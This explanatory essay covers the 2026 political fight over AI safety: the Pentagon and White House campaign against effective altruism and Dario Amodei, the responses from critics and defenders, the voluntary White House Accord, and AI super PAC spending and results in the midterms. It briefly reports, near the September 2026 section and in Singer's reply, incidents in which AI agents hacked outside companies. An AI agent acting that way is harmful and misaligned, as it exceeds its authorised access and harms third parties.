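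Hegseth blamed Anthropic's philosophy. He accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism (quoted in Forlini) to force the military into submission, and he mocked its "defective altruism".

His explanation fits the dispute badly. People can object to mass surveillance without caring about shrimp or the distant future, and Anthropic's exception protected Americans in particular, which does not fit an ideology of world citizenship. Hegseth had a better argument available that did not involve philosophy, which is that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should decide how to use weapons within the law. Anthropic could answer that any company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. But applying the label "effective altruism" to his opponents made Hegseth's dispute over contract terms sound like a conflict of loyalties.

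### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training large models there and at OpenAI. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, credits his resignation letter with introducing many people to the fear of AI. Coxon wrote that the people building the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Within a week Amodei had proposed a slowdown, partly in response to several incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in calling for one.

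On Monday 14 September, shares in chipmakers and other companies that depend on new data centres fell steeply. Trump appeared that day with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Scribner reports that he told Huang "The robots will not be taking over" and "The whole thing is a hoax". Online, he compared fear of AI to the investigation of his links with Russia and to global warming, and wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. The following Saturday he promised not to hinder the industry's growth and announced an "AI Force", but did not make clear what it would be.

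The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, then named effective altruism as the conspiracy. The account of the department's chief technology officer posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, under a picture of Trump with a raised fist. Emil Michael, who holds that office and is under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that a deep-rooted and "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind the calls for AI safety, and he also called it dangerous. A second post, on 16 September, read "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an article for Imperial College London's student newspaper. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, treated the posts as part of a deliberate effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

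Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, but readers of the right-wing press may have been more familiar with it, because Breitbart News and the New York Post had been publishing similar accusations for months. In May the Breitbart columnist John Nolte wrote that the real existential risk was letting effective altruism reach "its sinister globalist goal".

### The memo on Dario Amodei

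In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. A political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote it for him to read. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) does not name the adviser. The memo is good evidence of what one of Trump's allies expected to persuade him, but weaker evidence of what the administration as a whole believed.

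The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and counted Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The adviser also named his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who is married to Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell and later head of Open Philanthropy, and called these ties "the Anthropic knot". The family connection and the company's early links to the movement's donors are real. But the movement's founders were philosophers at Oxford and charity researchers in New York, and Amodei was at most an early sympathiser.

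According to the memo, the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. Some of these charges are much more accurate than others.

Effective altruists send most of their charity abroad because it saves more lives there, not because they value foreigners above citizens. Loyalty to one's country does not easily change that choice. Bednets are so cheap that even a donor who valued each American a hundred times as highly as each foreigner could do more good, by her own values, by buying them than by giving at home.

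Some effective altruists do fund research on shrimp welfare, but few neglect their children to do it. Giving What We Can asks people to give away a tenth of their income, which leaves nine-tenths for themselves and their families. The charge about future people is accurate for strong longtermists but much less accurate for the movement as a whole, since only about a quarter of the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey wanted longtermist causes to be the main focus. The last charge applies to a small number of people whose views alarm many others in AI safety. Williams would make a similar charge in November, from the opposite side of the argument about AI.

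The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried without directly connecting any of them with Amodei, and seems intended to make him look strange. Some months before the memo, Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with Trump. White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird", one of them told Curi and Caputo. People around Trump also thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and veterans of the Biden administration.

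### Sankar's case against the movement

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made the argument more carefully than any official. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), published in The Free Press on the day the shares fell, calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". Sankar argues that its ideas and money run through the institutions that want to build AI and to govern it. He says Americans deserve to know this because effective altruists want to restrict their access to the most important technology of the century.

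Effective altruists rank needs by a common measure. Sankar argues that anyone who does this consistently has to ask why one country, or even one species, should come first, and why we should value our own children more than the countless generations after them. He thinks a movement that finds these questions hard should not have power over a particular nation. He compares its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply.

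Compact's *misanthropic altruism* gives a warmer version of the moral objection. It claims that effective altruists treat a parent's preference for their own daughter's smile over a stranger's as a defect left over from evolution. The magazine holds that people's obligations begin with the particular places where they live and the particular people they live among.

This is a serious position in moral philosophy, and many people who have never voted for Trump hold it. It applies most strongly to governments. A private donor may help whomever she likes, but officials act on behalf of citizens who pay taxes and expect protection, so an adviser who secretly gave Americans no priority would betray their trust. Effective altruists who seek government jobs should be able to explain how they deal with this obligation.

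Yet the objection does not support the administration's policy on AI. An AI that killed everyone would kill about 340 million Americans. If the chance of that is one in a hundred, a tenth of Ord's estimate, the expected toll is 3.4 million Americans, more than twice as many as have died in all the country's wars. A patriot who believed that figure would want strict precautions even if they ignored foreigners and future generations. Sankar and Trump want to go faster because they do not believe it. Their real disagreement with Amodei is over the size of the danger, which an essay about divided loyalties does not settle.

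In October, Shyam Sankar, the CTO of Palantir, told CBS that people in Silicon Valley had filled a "god-shaped hole" with "the machine God of AGI", and that researchers had taken up smoking to show how sure they were that AI would cure cancer. He called this a mass psychosis. Gruber (2026), in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*, was delighted by the story and assumed that it was about Anthropic, but Sankar had not named anyone. Even if the story is true, believing that AI will be powerful enough to cure cancer is compatible with fearing it, because people in AI safety are afraid of very powerful AI.

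The comparison with Lenin is partly true. Longtermists have not explained who should decide for everyone else, and a few donors do pay for much of the field. Compact counts $1.25 billion in 2025 grants from six funders aligned with the movement. But Lenin's vanguard seized the state, while people in AI safety mostly lobby for laws that elected legislators can reject. If those laws fail, decisions about AI will stay with the heads of a few companies, who are also unelected, rather than pass to ordinary Americans.

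### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The administration's most practical argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, China will eventually have the stronger AI, which would affect the armed forces as well as the economy. Vance raised this in 2025, and many people who take AI's risks seriously find it hard to answer.

Whether a slowdown would lose the United States its lead over China depends on how long it lasts and whether China joins. If the United States paused alone for longer than its lead, it would lose that lead. A shorter pause would shrink the lead, and one that China joined might not affect it. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown, the only kind that would meet his objection, though he could reasonably doubt that China would keep its word.

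The movement's record on China is also more hawkish than the campaign suggested. Olvera says the ordinary work of her acquaintances in AI safety includes making sure nobody evades the export controls that keep advanced chips from China. Trump, by contrast, decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers. Anyone mainly concerned with staying ahead of China would have reason to prefer the effective altruists' position on chip exports.

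### Markets, money and the midterms

Forlini also attributes the attacks to the administration's desire to keep AI regulation from being considered and its fear that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Futrelle makes the second point more rudely, writing that the one thing Trump understands about the economy is that less spending on AI would make the market "very sad". Congressional elections were also less than two months away.

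The fall in share prices explains the timing well but not the hostility, because Sacks and Hegseth had attacked the movement when the market was not reacting to anything Amodei had said. It also does not explain why Amodei was the target. Altman and Musk wanted a slowdown too, and nobody is known to have circulated a memo about either of them in the White House. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates considered Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Musk would have been a far more awkward target because he had spent heavily to elect Trump.

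Some of the online outrage also seems to have been paid for. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid, over more than a year, to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group with undisclosed donors and links to Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against the AI companies. Most of its evidence of payment is indirect, and it does not show that anyone paid for the Pentagon's posts.

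Sankar's interests conflict. Palantir earns a great deal from the Pentagon, which had just fallen out with Anthropic, but it also relies on Anthropic's models. Constantin (2026) reported on 1 November, in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*, that the partnership continued, so Sankar evidently did not think the ideology was dangerous enough to stop doing business with Anthropic.

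### How Singer, Anthropic and other effective altruists replied

Peter Singer's reply, which Jamil posted on his newsletter on 20 October, defends the movement mostly by pointing to its work for the poor. He compares the lives that GiveWell's donors are expected to save with the deaths from the administration's aid cuts. He also retells his old thought experiment, in which anyone would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond. Singer thinks that people in rich countries constantly face the same choice, since bednets are cheap. He ends by asking readers what they owe to others, which is his real disagreement with Vance.

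Singer argues that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI systems might not do what people wanted, and that the recent hacking incidents have proved them right. He adds, "I am not an AI doomer", and says that AI can go well. The incidents support that warning, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, because breaking into a database requires far less capability than overpowering humanity.

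Singer also says that effective altruists inspired the leaders of AI companies to call for a slower pace. He means this as praise, but he also concedes much of Sankar's claim about the movement's influence. One of Singer's readers, Vasant Dhar, worried about what he called the "alternating cycles of utopia, warnings, and self-flagellation" among effective altruists who run technology companies. Many people who know nothing about the philosophy have probably noticed the same pattern.

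Anthropic, by contrast, plays down its connection to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said in interviews that he is not a member of the movement. The company was distancing itself well before the Pentagon's posts. Its leaders may be right that they never adopted the label, but the memo was only partly about the label.

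Olvera objects to both the movement's attackers and the loudest members of her own side. She says one wing of AI safety puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 percent, and she suspects that many of its members privately think the chance is smaller and exaggerate it to make people act. In her experience, much of the movement finds that dishonest. She wants people to look at the movement's other achievements, such as helping to ban the pesticides most often used for suicide in poor farming countries. Sri Lanka's bans reduced suicides by about 70 percent. She also complains that most effective altruists kept quiet while the administration and the press defined them by AI.

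Her account of that wing is plausible, though it rests on conversations with people she knows. But most effective altruists who reject near-certain doom are still worried. Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey wanted a pause or a dramatic slowdown, and people can want that whether they put the chance of doom at 5 percent or 50 percent. The administration objected to the policy, so it would still have objected if the movement had been more careful with its probabilities.

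### Left-wing critics joined in for the opposite reason

While the Pentagon was accusing effective altruists of holding AI back, writers on the left accused them of serving the people who build it. In The Nation, Futrelle mocks Trump's conspiracy theory and Breitbart's "far-left" billionaires, but he argues that the administration attacked the movement for the wrong fault and that its excesses are far worse than fear of AI. In The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis finds it fitting that an administration hostile to "both effectiveness and altruism" would attack the movement, but also condemns it as a creed for oligarchs.

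Two other critics think the beliefs resemble a cult. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asks why anyone should bet the economy and democracy on the arrival of a machine that will solve every human problem. She notes that SpaceX, which went public in June, relied on that prospect in its pitch to investors. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism a dangerous cult and Anthropic "basically an EA organization", and warns that the sale of its shares will bring the movement billions of dollars.

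Torres and Trump's adviser agree on Amodei's place in the movement and on its cultishness, but they draw opposite conclusions. The adviser thinks the cult will stifle a useful industry, while Torres and Maréchal think such beliefs drive the industry forward. Both effects are possible, because people who expect AI to be immensely powerful may want to stop it or to build it first, and effective altruists have tried to do both.

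The two sides disagree about where the movement stands politically. Mathur writes that nearly all the powerful people in this dispute are "Right-of-Centre Americans", while Trump's allies complain of liberals and Democrats. The surveys of effective altruists clearly support Trump's allies, but they don't support Breitbart's label "far-left".

One Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company sounded much like the administration, telling Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous".

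### From hoax to White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after Curi and Caputo revealed the memo, Amodei met Trump at the White House. Musk, Brockman, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google also attended, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, signed what the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

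*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the six AI companies' promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making them legally binding. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

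The accord does not slow anything down, so Trump got what he wanted in that respect. But two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, he had asked companies to guard against it, and people in AI safety had long recommended outside audits. Officials were apparently willing to accept modest precautions from people whose philosophy they ridiculed. Some of them had been similarly pragmatic earlier in the year, when they set aside their complaints about Anthropic. The accord's effect will depend on what the auditors may inspect and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

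### Has the right appropriated longtermism?

The campaign is strong evidence against the claim that the American right as a whole has appropriated longtermism. Trump's adviser listed concern for future people among the movement's offences, along with concern for shrimp, and evidently expected the president to find it absurd. Vance puts the rest of the world last in his order of loyalties, which also conflicts with the longtermist premise that people's welfare counts equally whenever they live.

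The theory that right-wing investors used longtermism while it brought them prestige and dropped it once it required restraint fits Thiel fairly well, but not Sacks, Andreessen or Musk. Even Thiel had broken with the AI safety researchers by January 2023, long before the administration took an interest. Sacks and Andreessen never took up longtermism. Musk fits the theory worst, because longtermist books have influenced him more than any other investor on the right, and in September he sided with Amodei on the pace of AI, against a president he had helped to elect.

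Gyauch-Lewis and Torres can concede all this and keep their main complaint, which is about wealth. There were very rich people on both sides of the September quarrel. Trump supported investors who wanted fast growth, while many effective altruists sympathized with Anthropic's founders and early backers, some of whom were about to become far richer. The quarrel shows that longtermism does not belong to the right, but it does not settle whether the idea is too comfortable for billionaires of any party.

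The administration did borrow one term when, on the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Bostrom, who used the word as the title of his 2014 book, meant a mind that greatly surpasses human beings and might escape their control. Trump's order applies the term to all AI, including spam filters used by agencies.

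## How does AI safety divide the Republican and Democratic coalitions?

Strict AI rules divide both parties. Trump's officials presented AI safety as a left-wing cause, but some of his most loyal supporters want to restrain AI companies. Some Democrats would rather work with those companies than fight them. Much of the tech right wanted a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's budget bill.

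*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55 to 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In every poll that reported results by party, Democrats were more worried than Republicans.

In Congress, party is a poor predictor of members' views on most AI questions. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans and Democrats had similar average scores on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed widely only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These averages don't show how divided each party is, because a party of moderates can have the same average as a party split between extremes.

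### Populists and religious conservatives against the tech right

Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now host of the *War Room* podcast, is the best-known populist critic of AI. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it.

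Conservatives who distrust AI worry about the power of a small, unaccountable elite and about AI's effects on children, families and local communities. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* counts among them Senator Josh Hawley and more conventional Republicans such as Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. They tend to favour limits on children's use of chatbots and on data centre construction. They are vaguer about jobs, because protecting workers from automation would require more government intervention than many Republicans are comfortable with.

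Hawley has also taken up a central demand of AI safety researchers. In September 2025 he and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a federal testing programme before release.

Religious conservatives also argue that God gave human beings their dignity, so trying to surpass or replace them is wrong even if it can be done safely. Secular researchers rarely make this argument. Hawley made a version of it at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, where he said that Americanism and transhumanism could not coexist.

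Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, is unusual in being both a conservative and an effective altruist. At the same conference, he challenged Shyam Sankar of Palantir from the audience, saying that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism and that the people in the industry were secular, globalist transhumanists. A year later, Sankar made a similar complaint about effective altruists, accusing them of being unable to put their own country first.

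The tech right wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws, and Trump has taken its side. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, blames this on Sacks, Trump's main adviser on AI. He said in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Sacks represented an industry whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

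Republicans would find it hard to turn against AI. Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs* that doing so would break the alliance between the tech right and the MAGA movement, which already needs careful handling. Many Republican voters also own shares, and technology shares have risen a great deal since Trump took office. The public sides with the populists on data centres, but so far the tech right has had much more influence over what the administration does.

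### Humans First and the charge of infiltration

Humans First tries to turn conservative discontent into pressure on Republican politicians. Its leader is Amy Kremer, an organiser from the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, used to speak for Trump's campaign. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), the group says it represents the MAGA base, but a source familiar with the administration said that nobody in it had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". Some conservative outlets have disowned it, and critics call it astroturf, an organised campaign posing as a grassroots one.

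In a post on X, Sacks called Humans First a play for power and censorship. He claimed that effective altruists were behind it and were using it to turn conservatives against the AI industry and stop technological progress. He linked to an article by Jordan Schachtel, which claimed that an effective altruist "machine" had infiltrated the right.

Miller replied that he belonged to Humans First and was also an AI safety advocate, an effective altruist and a political conservative. He was angry at what he saw as a misrepresentation, and thought effective altruists should fight back harder when senior officials smeared them. He had no time to write a full rebuttal but offered to promote other people's. One effective altruist suggested that the best defenders would be fair-minded outsiders who knew the movement well enough to recognise an unfair attack.

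Miller's membership in Humans First partly supports Sacks's charge of infiltration, since it means at least one effective altruist belongs to the group. But Miller is a conservative who openly says he is an effective altruist, whereas an infiltrator would hide it. Kremer was organising conservatives two years before the name "effective altruism" existed. Sacks would have a better case if donors close to the movement paid for Humans First and decided what it did.

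Other conservatives have looked into who funds organisations that warn of AI's dangers. Crozier (2026) made a similar accusation about these organisations in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Conservatives are entitled to know who funds such groups, and they could ask the same about the influencers who, according to Model Republic, were probably paid to promote the industry's views.

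Miller has also been a controversial ally within AI safety. Habryka says he appreciates some of Miller's work but objects to his hundreds of insulting posts on social media. Habryka also accused him of calling for violence, but another rationalist searched the posts and mostly found Miller arguing against it. One commenter in the discussion warned that conservatives might be reading it to decide whether to ally with rationalists. The commenter claimed to share more of the community's ideals than conservatives do, and asked how rationalists who couldn't get along with such a person expected to get along with conservatives. Another thought such conservatives had too little influence to decide Republican policy.

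### How the largest donor treats the right

Conservatives who work on AI safety have had few rich supporters, and the field's largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, is a Democrat. In September 2016 he and Cari Tuna pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump. In the essay announcing the pledge, they said the Republican campaign set its supporters against the rest of the world. They hoped their gifts would show Republicans that a campaign built on fear would provoke opposition. In 2020 Moskovitz gave more than $20 million to a super PAC that supported Joe Biden.

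These gifts are separate from the couple's charitable grants, which cannot go to candidates. A donor can vote for one party and still fund research by people in the other. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, funded some work outside the left, such as research on immigration at the Niskanen Center, which former libertarians had founded.

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas. Moskovitz explained on the EA Forum that controversial grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, besides using his money. Habryka, whose organisation lost Good Ventures' support, has said that the foundation is also unwilling to fund much right-of-centre policy work. He has a stake in the dispute, and Good Ventures did not describe its cuts in terms of left and right, so its caution about controversial grants is much better established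 than any rule against funding conservatives.

Even without a rule, donor caution could affect the field's politics. Coefficient Giving recommends grants, but Good Ventures must approve any that use its money. A think tank that hopes for a large grant has a reason to avoid partners who might embarrass the donor, and a conservative group that expects to be refused may never apply. When Republicans took control of the White House and Congress in January 2025, the new officials trusted few people in AI safety groups.

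The limits Good Ventures announced cannot explain why the field had so few conservatives to begin with, because AE Studio's survey had found the shortage before the announcement. AE Studio later tried to reach the right and published a conservative case for alignment research in November 2024.

Many effective altruists have been warier of party politics than Moskovitz and Tuna. Before the 2020 election, a member of the movement posted on the EA Forum about efforts to help Democrats, but withdrew the post within 12 hours because readers had voted it down almost to zero. One reader feared a spiral in which people who disagreed with the movement's politics would leave and the movement would become even more closely tied to one side. The EA Surveys suggest that the movement's members already leaned heavily to one side, although it had not endorsed a party.

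### Safety groups, ethics researchers and populists on the left

The AI industry has at least three kinds of critic on the left, and they want different things. AI safety groups mainly want rules for the most powerful models. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, identify a group of Democrats who have adopted the safety lobby's demands, such as independent audits of leading models and limits on selling advanced chips to hostile countries.

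Researchers in AI ethics want companies to answer for the harm their products already do, and many distrust executives' warnings of doom. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls such warnings misdirection. He complains that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic talk like "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger" that somebody else should prevent. This is a fair criticism of people who could slow their own companies down, but it doesn't help much in judging how large the danger is. Amodei would also answer that a company that slows down alone will lose its place to a rival.

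The populists care most about who controls AI and who profits from it. Bernie Sanders is their most prominent leader in Congress. They want moratoriums on new data centres. They also want to protect workers, usually through taxes, as in a bill that Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs introduced in August 2026.

Suppose a company's AI model passes every safety audit, and an insurer uses it to replace half its claims staff. A safety group might be satisfied. An ethics researcher would ask whether the model treats claimants fairly and who can appeal against its decisions. A populist would object that the owners kept the savings while the staff lost their jobs, even if the model made no mistakes. All three might support a moratorium on data centres, since it would slow the technology, limit its local harms and give workers some bargaining power.

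Other Democrats think their party is already too hostile to technology. Dave Vorland, a former Biden official, makes this argument in a paper for the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left industry group. Saunders summarises it in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*. Vorland thinks the party's attacks on technology companies failed to win over working-class voters and put off young men. He cites a November 2025 poll in which the seven biggest technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" scored −2. The poll suggests people like particular companies more than the industry, but it came before much of the 2026 backlash against data centres. The Chamber of Progress also has an interest in Vorland's conclusion.

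Some progressives hope to work with the right. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told Axios that he sees common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns?

The dispute over AI drew heavy spending in the 2026 midterm elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. That total includes money from both supporters of light regulation and those who wanted more.

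*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the spenders into three camps. The table follows Gage's account, with the November election results in the last column.

| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light rules and one federal law that overrides the states | Lost the three competitive races it picked; won safe seats and one Florida district |
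| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked non-profit; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All 11 targets lost |

Anthropic gave the non-profit money on the condition that it not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Such a gift can still support campaigns indirectly, because paying for an organisation's other work can free its remaining money for them.

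Gage puts direct spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million, based on the campaign finance tracker run by Transformer, an AI newsletter. The safety and populist groups, which wanted stricter rules, spent $44.4 million, about 60 percent more than the $27.9 million spent by the tech right, which wanted lighter ones. A separate tracker, run by the writer Molly White, shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

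The two totals differ by only 9 percent, and other counts are similar. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI together and $170 million for cryptocurrency alone, which leaves $80 million for AI. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put the industry side's spending at just over $29 million a few days before the vote, slightly above Gage's figure. A total between $70 million and $80 million therefore seems reliable.

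Estimates of the industry's spending on individual races are less certain. For Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, they range from $3.2 million in official records to $4.8 million in press reports. The totals also leave out much of what the networks did with their money. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Sledge's analysis, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), found that it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

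### Alex Bores and the primaries

The two large networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future opposed him because he had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Stan's figures for the race add up to about $23 million, and Fortune (2026) gives $27 million. The counts probably differ because they include different groups.

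Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" in comments reproduced by Encode AI, a group that favours regulation. He argued that it showed how much money the safety side could raise.

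Carson was bound to find something good in the result, but later events partly support his view. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September. The group had hoped to frighten politicians away from regulating AI, which is much harder when an opponent can match its spending.

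The industry's super PACs then avoided most close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Safe seats also attract super PACs because backing certain winners improves their record. White found that the main cryptocurrency network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

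### Why the Democratic wave makes the results hard to read

In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. Most of the candidates the AI industry supported in close races were Republicans, as were most of those the populists attacked, so the swing to the Democrats would have produced the same results even if no voter had cared about AI.

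Gage's results cover 20 general-election contests in which one of the three camps backed or attacked a candidate by name. Two were in California, where both finalists can belong to the same party. The Republican lost 17 of the other 18, and the exception was Pete Ricketts, who kept his Senate seat in Nebraska. A forecaster could therefore have predicted almost all of these 18 results from party alone, without knowing anything about AI.

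The populists' record of 11 wins also counts the defeat of the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice, because Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together both opposed him. Of the ten people they defeated, nine were Republicans. The national swing against Trump's party could explain every defeat except that of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles.

The AI safety network Public First backed candidates in both parties, and its Democrats won while nearly all its Republicans lost. One of its winners was Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53. In a Florida district, Public First supported the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by the industry group Leading the Future. Party explains that result better than anyone's views on AI do.

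Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the morning after the election to have lost were AI boosters. This would suggest that supporting AI hurt them only if boosters were less common among Republicans who won in similarly close districts. House Republicans tend to side with the industry on data centres, so one would expect many boosters among the losers anyway.

Few voters named AI as their most important issue, but many said it influenced their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5 percent of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll before the election named AI or data centres as their top issue. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. The results are compatible because the first poll asked people to name a single issue in their own words, while the second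 asked about AI directly and let them count several issues as major. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters cited corruption and the cost of living.

Hashim concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes for Congress. He used to handle communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism and writes for readers who worry about AI, so he had reason to claim a victory for AI safety. Because he didn't, his judgement is more credible than those of the super PACs, which all said they were pleased or would be back in 2028.

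Ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, because they have no party label. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, including in conservative places. Many of them were probably worried about electricity bills, water and noise. The results show that data centres are unpopular with both Republican and Democratic voters, but not that either group wants audits of AI models or a ban on superintelligence.

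### Democrats in control of Congress

Democrats won without agreeing on much about AI. Adam Hamilton took a Senate seat in Kansas as a religious moderate, while Abdul El-Sayed won in Michigan as a progressive. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split into more than two camps, which a party insider described as "various tribes warring in the dark". Progressives want moratoriums, whereas business-friendly Democrats would let data centres go ahead if developers agreed to benefit the local community. Others want to begin with popular measures, such as the disclosure rules California and New York already have, or limits on addictive features aimed at children.

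Democrats cannot pass a strict law without Republican votes. With 56 senators, they would be four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the law, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. By Hashim's early figures, they would be at least 11 votes short in the Senate and 29 short in the House. Hawley and other Republicans who distrust AI companies may therefore have more influence over AI law in a Democratic Congress than they had in a Republican one.

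## Should progressive researchers distance themselves from the billionaires' longtermism?

Progressive researchers have good reason to criticise what Musk and other billionaires have done, but weaker reasons to disown people who never joined the billionaires or to give up an idea because the billionaires like it. Effective altruists have argued about this since Musk bought Twitter in 2022. The choice now has practical consequences because a strict AI law would need votes from both parties in Congress.

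Researchers can distance themselves from a billionaire by publicly disowning him, refusing his money or platforms, or giving up a label they share with him. The main proposals are to disown Musk, drop the shared label or leave the movement, reclaim longtermism for the left, criticise acts but not people, and keep talking to whoever holds power.

### Disown Musk publicly

In early 2025, while Musk was dismantling USAID, a longtime supporter of effective altruism called on the movement to disown him. They wrote on the EA Forum that the movement was bad at separating itself from public figures who acted against its principles. They called its response to Bankman-Fried "late and weak" and said Musk was now a bigger problem. They argued that anyone who searched for Musk's name together with effective altruism should find the movement's leaders saying that he was not an altruist.

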